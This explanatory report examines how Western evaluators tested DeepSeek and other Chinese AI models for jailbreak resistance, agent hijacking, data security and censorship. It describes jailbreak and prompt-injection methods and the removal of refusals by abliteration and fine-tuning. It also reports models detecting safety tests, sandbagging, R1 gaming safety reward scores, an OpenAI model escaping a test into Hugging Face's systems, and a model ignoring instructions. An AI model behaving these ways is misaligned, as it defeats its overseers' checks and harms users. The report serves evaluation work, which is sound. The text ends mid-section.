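# Which risks Western evaluators tested in DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models

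## Chinese open-weight models and the kinds of test applied to them

Chinese companies now make some of the world's most widely used large language models. People outside China have been testing these models for danger since January 2025, when the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released its R1 model. The testers include security companies, rival AI developers, nonprofit evaluators and two government bodies: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

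In their best-known tests of Chinese models, Western evaluators checked whether users could get past the models' refusals, whether user data was safe, and whether answers followed the Chinese state's positions. Western developers, by contrast, first check whether their own models could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Each of these is a risk domain, a kind of harm that an evaluation measures. Which domains did evaluators choose for the Chinese models, who chose them, and why?

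### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It is also open-weight, because DeepSeek published its weights (the 671 billion numbers set during training) under a licence that lets anyone download, run and alter them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that the chip maker Nvidia then suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history, and that President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call".

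Better models than R1 were available. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had reached the same score 130 days earlier. But few people in Washington had expected a Chinese startup to come that close, and the weights were free, so security teams could attack R1 without a contract or DeepSeek's permission. By September 2025, the US government's CAISI had also evaluated DeepSeek's models and faulted them on performance, cost, security and censorship.

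Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has replaced DeepSeek as the leading Chinese developer. On December 3, 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka puts the Chinese model 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which gives anyone who wants a strong downloadable model a reason to pick a Chinese one. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

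Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai's successor model, GLM-5.3, has drawn more attention for its hacking ability than any other open-weight model.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro looks close to the American models or well behind them, depending on the benchmark. In CAISI's tests, it matched Claude Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics problems, at 97.1%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored about 44%, Opus 4.8 about 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. The unpublished test is probably the better guide, since no developer can have trained on it.

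The fourth company, Alibaba, matters mostly because its models are so widely distributed. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen family became the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2025. Chinese open-weight models are also widely used, at least among developers. They made up seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, according to *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026).

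### Capability, safeguards and propensity

An evaluator who asks a model how to make a certain pathogen spread more easily might want to find out at least three things, each of which requires a different test.

A capability test measures whether a model can produce the right answer. The evaluator disables or works around as many refusals as possible, then has experts or an answer key grade the responses. Any remaining refusals distort the results, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that can't. For this reason, CAISI ran its capability tests on American models with system-level safeguards disabled, meaning the filters and classifiers that a provider runs around a model. It left model-level safeguards, the refusals that developers train into a model, in place on every model, so some of its capability scores may still be a little low.

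A safeguard test instead checks whether an ordinary user would get an answer. The evaluator asks the model the same question with its protections on and records whether it refuses. The answer need not be scored for accuracy, and CAISI's own set of sensitive biology questions scores only compliance and detail. A model that supplies a detailed protocol does badly on such a test even if the protocol would be useless to an attacker, while a model with expert knowledge does well if it refuses firmly.

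The last possibility is that the model knows the answer and hides it. An evaluator can check for this with a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its user. The evaluator might ask the pathogen question once in a routine biology quiz and again after letting the model learn that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use. A drop in accuracy the second time would suggest deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

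Results of this last kind are the hardest to trust, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the evaluator Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had shown almost none of this awareness a few months earlier and had since come close to the American ones. Capability tests would also be unreliable if a model that recognised one deliberately did badly.

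GLM-5.3 has been through all three kinds, and the results don't reduce to one another. The security firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, which is a capability result. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a propensity result; both appear in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). For the safeguards there is the work of Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They got past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. (Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which sells Claude.)

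Some widely reported tests fit this scheme only loosely. A state-narrative test counts how often a model's answers repeat what the Chinese government wants repeated or omit what it wants omitted, so it is effectively a propensity test. An inspection of DeepSeek's phone app for leaks of user data examines ordinary software rather than the model.

### Jailbreaks, hijacked agents and attack success rates

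Most safeguard tests involve a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The user is the attacker, and the possible victim is someone else.

In agent hijacking, the victim is the person the agent is supposed to serve. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it do things like read a mailbox or run a program. An attacker plants instructions in an email, document or other data that the agent reads while working, and the agent then acts for the attacker. A company choosing a model to handle its correspondence may care a great deal about hijacking and hardly at all about pathogen questions.

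Evaluators report both as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack scenarios in which the attack worked. Two rates are comparable only if the testers agreed on what to try and what to count as a success, which they seldom did.

CAISI's hijacking rates depend on several choices in the test's design. The model works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The test combines four malicious tasks with three places to plant the attacker's instructions. For each model and each combination, CAISI uses a practice set to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then scores that attack on new scenarios. An evaluator who used one fixed attack against every model would probably find lower hijacking rates for the same models.

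GLM-5.2 scored zero on that test, which showed only that the known attacks had failed. CAISI then ran an automated system that kept inventing new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

Success is just as hard to define for jailbreaks. When CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, the model's answers to malicious hacking questions tended to contain less relevant detail than its answers without the jailbreak. A grader who checked only whether the model agreed to help would miss this loss of detail.

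Test results also depend on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating one. Its safeguards against hacking therefore look fairly good on the first set and absent on the second.

Comparisons between countries are also mismatched. In its safeguard tests, CAISI reached the American models through their makers' cloud services, with all the filters that the public gets, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no filters added. This gives a fair picture of what each group of users faces, but it is a poor way to find out whether Chinese developers train weaker refusals into their models, because only the American models had the extra protection of filters. CAISI warns that tests run through the Chinese companies' own services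 might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

### Three ways of using a Chinese model

The same model can reach a user by different routes, and the route decides which risks come with it.

The simplest route is the developer's own hosted service, either an app or a programming interface (API) through which other software sends text to the developer's servers. A Chinese company then controls the user's data and may send it to China. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the government could obtain it there by legal or extralegal means. Some models are available only this way at first. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, appeared on Moonshot's API on October 23, 2026, with the weights promised for November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

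Once a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines and sell access to it, which can also benefit the developer. Demand for the earlier Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days of its launch in July 2026, and releasing the weights offered a way for other companies to host it (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). If a trusted company outside China hosts the model, the text a user types never reaches the developer, but the original worry about user data returns if the host is a Chinese cloud company.

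The user can instead download the weights and run the model privately. Moonshot gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), so mainly organisations with powerful hardware can run the largest models this way. Smaller ones run on a laptop or even a phone.

| | Developer's app or API | Third-party host | Downloaded weights |
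|---|---|---|---|
| User data goes to a Chinese company | Yes | Only if the host is Chinese | No |
| Trained-in censorship | Present | Present unless the host retrains the model | Present unless the user retrains it |
| Filters around the model | Developer decides | Host decides | None unless the user adds them |
| Who can strip out trained-in refusals | The developer | The host | The user |
| Agent hijacking | Possible | Possible | Possible |

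Censorship persists however a model is accessed because much of it is in the weights. Chinese content rules shape the data a developer collects and how it trains the model, so downloaded copies are censored too. Meinhardt and colleagues add that various investigations have found this censorship fairly easy to remove, and that many business users don't seem to mind it. Removing it still requires someone to notice it and make the effort.

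A finding about one route may therefore not apply to another. A leak in DeepSeek's app doesn't affect a bank that runs the weights on its own servers, but the model's weakness to hijacking does.

### What a refusal is worth once the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use the downloaded copies, restrict accounts or tighten those copies' safeguards in response to new dangers, as the provider of a closed model can. Anyone with a copy can also train the model to stop refusing requests. One method, abliteration, identifies the internal activity associated with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

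CAISI treats its safeguard scores for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them, because it measured only what prompting can achieve and did not test any model with its refusals removed. A determined and competent attacker will use the model without its refusals, so the capability test is the relevant one for that attacker. This is a strong argument for testing the capabilities of open-weight models first.

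Safeguard tests still have some use even though people can modify open-weight models. Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience to modify it, and many will use a hosted version that they cannot modify. A business that builds a customer chatbot on an unmodified model also needs to know what the public can get the chatbot to say.

Refusals can also hinder security investigations. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

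Early testers of DeepSeek's R1 mostly checked whether it would refuse harmful requests. Cisco's researchers, for example, tried 50 harmful prompts and reported that R1 refused none of them.

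## Security companies' jailbreak tests of DeepSeek-R1

Cisco published that result on January 31, 2025, eleven days after R1 came out. The researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania and at Robust Intelligence, an AI security startup that Cisco had bought the year before. They picked 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used a program to search for jailbreaks for them on R1 and five American models.

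Cisco presents the program as an advance on the team's earlier method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model keeps rewording a request to get it past another. An attack counted as a success if the program found any jailbreak for the request, so R1's 100% measures how it withstands a persistent attacker. A model that refuses most harmful requests when asked directly can still score 100% if the program finds one wording that works for each.

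The team ran every model at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word, so that others could repeat the test. Software separated refusals from answers, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50, so almost anyone could afford a similar attack.

### What HarmBench asks for

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful requests for *HarmBench*, 400 of them text only and the rest with images. They started from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and looked for things most people would not want a public chatbot to do. A quarter of the text requests are about copyright. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives the number in each category for the other 300.

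| Category | What it covers | Text requests |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Song lyrics, passages from books | 100 |
| Cybercrime | Hacking, malware, getting past CAPTCHAs | 67 |
| Misinformation | Propaganda, election interference, defamation | 65 |
| Illegal activities | Fraud, trafficking, theft, violent crime, blackmail | 65 |
| Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological weapons, illegal drugs | 56 |
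| Harassment | Bullying, hate speech, encouraging self-harm | 25 |
| General harm | Graphic content, unsafe practices, privacy violations | 22 |

Of the 400 requests, 56 (14%) are in the chemical and biological category, but fewer than 56 concern weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because the category also includes illegal drugs. No category covers nuclear or radiological weapons, or the automation of AI research. A random sample of 50 requests would contain about seven from the chemical and biological category. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), an unrelated study, drew its own random sample of 50, which included eight from that category and 13 about copyright.

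Many HarmBench requests also ask for things that are easy to find online. Mazeika and colleagues modelled 200 of the requests on older collections. One of the team searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of two such collections and found about half within ten minutes. Another 100 HarmBench requests include a specific context, such as a profile of an invented voter, and the same search found nothing for these.

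HarmBench's grading rules make it purely a test of safeguards. A model fails a request for malicious code if it makes a clear attempt, even if the code doesn't run. Copyright requests are the exception, because the model fails only if it reproduces the protected text. Cisco's result therefore can't show whether R1 would help someone trying to build a weapon.

Cisco may have left copyright out of its sample. It gives six categories of harm in its summary but seven in its description of the method. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, lists six kinds of harmful output from R1, which match HarmBench's categories except for copyright. A random draw of 50 from all 400 requests would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing copyright, so if it was absent, Cisco must have drawn from the other 300. About nine of the 50 requests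 would then have been chemical and biological.

All 50 attacks on R1 worked, so it failed on every request in every category, including the chemical and biological ones. But 50 prompts split into six or seven categories are too few to give a reliable rate for each. Nine attacks out of nine would succeed about 39% of the time even if the true success rate were only 90%, and the other models' category rates are just as unreliable.

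### Whether R1 did worse than American models

The last column of this table gives a 95% confidence interval for each of Cisco's rates, calculated by the exact binomial method. Each interval is roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result.

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
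| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15–40% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the sixth model, came somewhere between Claude and Llama. Some reports, including SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, call the best performer o1. But Cisco's description of its method lists o1-preview, an early version that OpenAI had already replaced with the full o1 in December 2024. Dyos also attributes the 26% to o1-preview, as does Tangermann in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*.

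If the attack works on a share *p* of requests to R1, the chance of 50 successes in a row is *p*⁵⁰. This chance falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.93, the bottom of the interval. The attack might therefore have failed on up to 7% of requests in a larger test.

That range overlaps heavily with Llama's. In 100 attempts across the two models, Llama held out twice and R1 never did. If the two were equally weak, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time, so the test can't distinguish R1 from Llama. GPT-4o held out seven times. If it and R1 were equally weak, all seven refusals would come from the same model less than 2% of the time, so R1 was probably somewhat weaker than GPT-4o. R1 was far weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-preview.

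Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which is fair for two of the five. A commenter on Cisco's post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1. A business that wanted a strong downloadable model in January 2025 was quite possibly choosing between R1 and Llama, which had similar results in Cisco's test.

The intervals account only for chance in the choice of prompts, and the choice of attack can matter much more. GPT-4o's 86% and R1's 100% each come from one program in one month. In a later test of 15 models, Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, single-message attacks succeeded 18% of the time and conversation attacks 73%. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and for some of those eight the conversation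 attacks succeeded less often.

Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI Defense, a testing and protection product that uses a method similar to the one in its test. Its summary recommends that businesses put third-party guardrails around their models.

### Other early tests of R1

KELA, a company that tracks cybercriminals, reported jailbreaking R1 four days before Cisco did. According to Fortune (2025), KELA called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT after using jailbreaks to get help with ransomware, fabricated sensitive content, toxins and explosives. One was an old, well-known jailbreak that assigns the model a villainous persona. Fortune's account gives no sample size or success rate, so it shows that jailbreaks worked on R1 but not how often. SecurityWeek reports that several security firms jailbroke R1 with methods that other developers had dealt with long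 before, which suggests neglect by DeepSeek.

Adversa AI, another security company, also found R1 easy to jailbreak, according to Tangermann, though its chief executive said every model breaks with enough effort. Enkrypt AI, which sells safety and compliance tools, reported severe ethical and security weaknesses. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites the Cisco and Enkrypt AI reports as a reason for testing R1 in Chinese. It takes its risk domains from a Chinese government standard for AI services.

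The results of a jailbreak test may depend on which R1 the testers used. Alongside the full model, DeepSeek released six smaller ones with R1 in their names. It made them by distillation, training Alibaba's existing Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The distilled models have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and much of their behaviour may come from their original training. Techzine reports that IBM offered its customers only the distilled versions. Cisco and KELA both name R1 without a size, which normally means the full model.

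In *Illusory Safety* (2025), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested what attackers could do by fine-tuning models. Its researchers retrained the models on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests, which is possible with downloaded weights or through the fine-tuning services that American companies sell. R1 stopped refusing and still gave good answers. The safeguards in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were just as easy to remove. The large gap that Cisco measured between R1 and the safest American models is therefore a gap in resistance to prompts, and it may not matter to an attacker who can fine-tune a model.

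All of these studies either include weapons as a few items in a broad list of harms or leave them out. Cisco later ran a test devoted to biological weapons, but it tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Next Web reports that Cisco's researchers got past the models' guardrails within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%.

### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in an appendix to a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes the model. The appendix doesn't mention Cisco, but it addresses much of what Cisco reported, and its results agree with Cisco's main finding.

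For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 subcategories. It then randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
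| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time in DeepSeek's test, even though the test used fixed templates, which are easier to withstand than a program that keeps adapting its attacks. That result makes Cisco's figure hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. DeepSeek's test also showed a wider gap between R1 and GPT-4o, which failed against Cisco's program nearly as often as R1 but held up much better against the templates.

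DeepSeek's main defence is the filter on its own service. Software first compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If anything matches, DeepSeek-V3 checks the exchange against a set of safety rules, and the system can withdraw the answer. With the filter on, the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks fell to 4.3%, mostly because the service rejected 87% of those questions outright. DeepSeek advises other companies that host R1 to build a similar filter.

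DeepSeek describes the safety of the model without its filter as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The two models' results are close on plain questions, at 25% and 22%, but differ widely under jailbreak attacks. A mismatch like the one in CAISI's tests could explain part of this gap, since the American figures include any filters the providers run.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, scoring models by the share of safe answers. R1 got 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it, compared with 84.0% for o1 and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek blames the low score without the filter on requests about intellectual property. For example, it says R1 will write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked.

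Copyright requests can't account for most of R1's unsafe answers. If DeepSeek used all 400 text requests, a score of 35% means about 260 unsafe answers. Only 100 of the requests concern copyright, so even if R1 failed every one of them, it also failed at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%. If Cisco's sample contained no copyright requests, DeepSeek's explanation doesn't apply to Cisco's result.

DeepSeek's risk domains are similar to Cisco's. Its four main headings are discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour, and moral and ethical issues. They cover terrorism, drugs and cybercrime, but also marital fidelity, academic integrity and the treatment of elderly relatives. The paper's description of these categories doesn't mention biological or nuclear weapons. In a separate ethics statement, DeepSeek concedes that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that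 the model's better reasoning could make such plans more workable.

### Damaged safeguards or thin ones

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and the chain of thought is the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers. Another explanation is that DeepSeek put little work into safety training, so R1 had few safety mechanisms to begin with.

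Distillation can't have weakened R1, because DeepSeek used it after R1 was finished, to make the smaller models from R1's output.

DeepSeek built both R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, from V3-Base, a raw model not yet trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. R1 therefore didn't start with V3's safeguards, although Techzine understood Cisco to mean that R1's training had worn them away.

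DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model that scored R1's answers for safety. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning because, it says, R1 learned to game such scores when trained on them for longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, concludes that R1 had no extensive safety training.

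The best evidence for Cisco's view is the gap between V3 and R1, which were built from the same base model. When tested with DeepSeek's jailbreaks, V3 gave unsafe answers 36% of the time and R1 86%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found R1 substantially less safe than V3, and raised the possibility that training a model to reason makes it less safe. However, the two models' later training differed in several ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Isolating it would require training the same base twice with identical safety data, and including reasoning training only once.

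Some of the gap comes from what R1 writes while it reasons. On HarmBench without filters, V3 scored 67% and R1 35%. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and had only the final answer judged, R1's score rose to 58%. So Cisco was partly right to point to the chain of thought, which can contain harmful material even when the final answer is acceptable.

But reasoning models don't have to be this vulnerable to jailbreaks. OpenAI also trained o1-preview to reason, and it did best in Cisco's test, perhaps partly because OpenAI hides the full reasoning from users. R1's low cost isn't a good explanation either, since Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model from one of the world's richest companies, did about as badly.

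Other researchers also added refusals to R1-type models afterwards. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) did this with further safety training and, according to its full title, without harming the models' reasoning. One of its examples of success is a little odd, because the retrained model refuses to list ways in which people have been executed, information available in any encyclopedia. Still, if refusals can be added so easily without harming reasoning, R1's weakness looks more like an omission than something DeepSeek had to accept to make the model reason well.

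The way R1 failed also fits that account. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests well but did badly under jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues had seen even models whose developers had taken no particular safety measures, such as those of the French company Mistral, refuse direct requests. Models apparently learn to refuse such requests with little deliberate training, but developers have to work to make them resist attackers. Short, late safety training is the likelier main cause of R1's result, with some extra damage from the visible reasoning.

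Direct requests have since become a poor way to tell models apart. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* entry, which covers 81 models tested with direct requests, marks the benchmark as saturated. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested for FAR.AI in May 2026, refused every direct request but almost none under attack. The tested domains now included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

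## Data security: tests of DeepSeek's app and servers

While Cisco and others attacked R1 itself, other security companies examined the phone app, website and servers through which most people used it. Their results would have been the same with a different model behind the service, so they can't show whether R1 is dangerous. They still mattered to many people, because DeepSeek's chatbot was by then the most downloaded app in the United States.

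### The open database

In January 2025, Wiz, a cloud-security firm, examined DeepSeek because R1 was in the news. Its researchers found about 30 publicly reachable web addresses under deepseek.com. Most looked harmless, such as the chatbot's page and the API instructions, but two also accepted connections on ports that ordinary websites don't use. Within minutes, the researchers had found a database through these ports that required no password.

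One table in the database held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys (secret codes that let software use a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. One exchange can leave several entries, so the number of entries isn't the number of conversations. Anyone who found the database could take full control of it from an ordinary web browser. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, depending on its settings. Wiz's researchers didn't try this, and stopped after listing what was there.

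Wiz told DeepSeek about the exposed database, and DeepSeek promptly closed it to outsiders. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else had accessed it, but its researchers found it in minutes, so other people may have found it too.

Wiz concluded that "the real dangers often come from basic risks" rather than futuristic threats that get more attention. That is a reasonable view of what is most likely to harm a chatbot's users in a given month.

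### What the app and the website sent

NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and inspected what it stored and sent. It found that the app sent some data over the internet without encryption. iPhones have a built-in protection against this, but DeepSeek had switched it off for the whole app.

The unencrypted data went to two addresses that registered the device, and included the phone's language and operating system. Some of the larger second batch had its own encryption. The addresses that handled logins, chats and message history all used HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Someone eavesdropping on a café's wireless network could therefore have learned that a customer used DeepSeek, and on what kind of phone, but apparently could not have read the customer's questions.

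NowSecure was concerned that many small facts together can identify a person. It imagined two people asking the same question about nanoparticles. A spy would be much more interested in the one using a new iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, than in the one who appears to be a student. The app also recorded the device's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name.

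Some of the other flaws were bad security practice. The app used an outdated cipher, Triple DES, with a key written into its code, where anyone who took the app apart could find it. In the case NowSecure traced, this weak encryption protected only a user ID that the app had generated. The app also cached usernames and passwords on the phone, where someone holding the unlocked phone could recover them.

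Some device data went to Volcengine, a cloud service from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that NowSecure couldn't tell whether ByteDance was only renting out computers or also had a share in the data. One Volcengine address led to a machine in the United States on an American company's network, but the data could have been sent on from there.

Feroot Security, a Canadian company, examined DeepSeek's website. Tau (2025), in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, reported that Feroot had found heavily disguised code on the login page. Once deciphered, the code showed links to the identity-checking systems of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. US regulators had refused China Mobile permission to operate in the United States in 2019. The Associated Press asked two academics to check the code,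 and both confirmed the links.

Nobody saw data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America. One of the academics, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. Feroot's chief executive found it hard to believe the code was there by accident. It was probably deliberate, but a Chinese chatbot could have an ordinary reason to include it, since many of its users in China are China Mobile customers who might log in through their phone company.

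### Regulators in South Korea, Italy and Germany

Outside testers can see only what leaves a phone or browser, but South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, could also get documents from DeepSeek. On April 24, 2025, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). One of the four was Volcano Engine, the ByteDance affiliate that runs Volcengine. NowSecure had seen device data going there, but the commission found that DeepSeek had also sent the company the full text of users' prompts.

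DeepSeek replied that it needed the transfers for security and to improve the service. The commission answered that neither purpose required whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10.

The investigation also weakened the widely repeated charge that DeepSeek collected the patterns and rhythms of users' typing. DeepSeek's privacy policy had said that it did, but the company told the commission that it had never done this in any country and had included the clause while still designing the service. It then removed the clause.

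Downloads of the app stopped in South Korea on February 15, 2025, although the website stayed open. They resumed on April 28. By then, DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse both the foreign transfers and the use of their chats for training. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the commission had not yet verified that the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted. The case ended on November 27, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

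Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025 what data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On January 30, it ordered DeepSeek to limit its processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, calls the order definitive, meaning that it has no end date. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority requested DeepSeek to provide information* ends with the order and lists the case as still under investigation.

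The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) went further than South Korea and objected to the transfers themselves. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may send personal data abroad only if the data stays about as well protected there as in Europe. The EU has made no finding that China meets this standard, so DeepSeek had to provide its own safeguards, and it could not convince the commissioner that it had. On May 6, 2025, the commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its apps from German stores, but DeepSeek did not comply.

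On June 27, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to block it. Neither seems to have announced a decision.

South Korea let DeepSeek's service return and keep sending data to Chinese companies, as long as DeepSeek told users and let them refuse. This would not satisfy Berlin, because telling users and getting their consent doesn't change what Chinese authorities may do with the data.

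### Bans on government devices

Governments moved faster to protect their own staff. By mid-February 2025, Taiwan had banned DeepSeek's services from its ministries and Australia had banned them from all government devices, according to Benzinga. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Texas, New York and Virginia were among the first American states to act. The US Navy and the Department of Commerce also banned DeepSeek from government devices.

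Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists unencrypted data and possible access by the Chinese government as reasons for the ban, along with R1's weakness to jailbreaks and its failure to block harmful prompts. The first two are good reasons to take an app off a civil servant's phone, but jailbreaks are a strange one, since the civil servant would have to be the attacker.

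The widest American ban came in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order was dated July 24 and made public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that it also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions if they have a compelling reason. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) notes that the order doesn't apply to private computers or personal use.

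Most of the reasons DHS gives concern the hosted service: servers in China, personal details that users enter when they open an account, and flaws in the iPhone app, for which it cites NowSecure. These don't apply to an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The main reason that still applies to such a product is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but DHS reports no test that found any.

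### What the findings mean for each way of using the model

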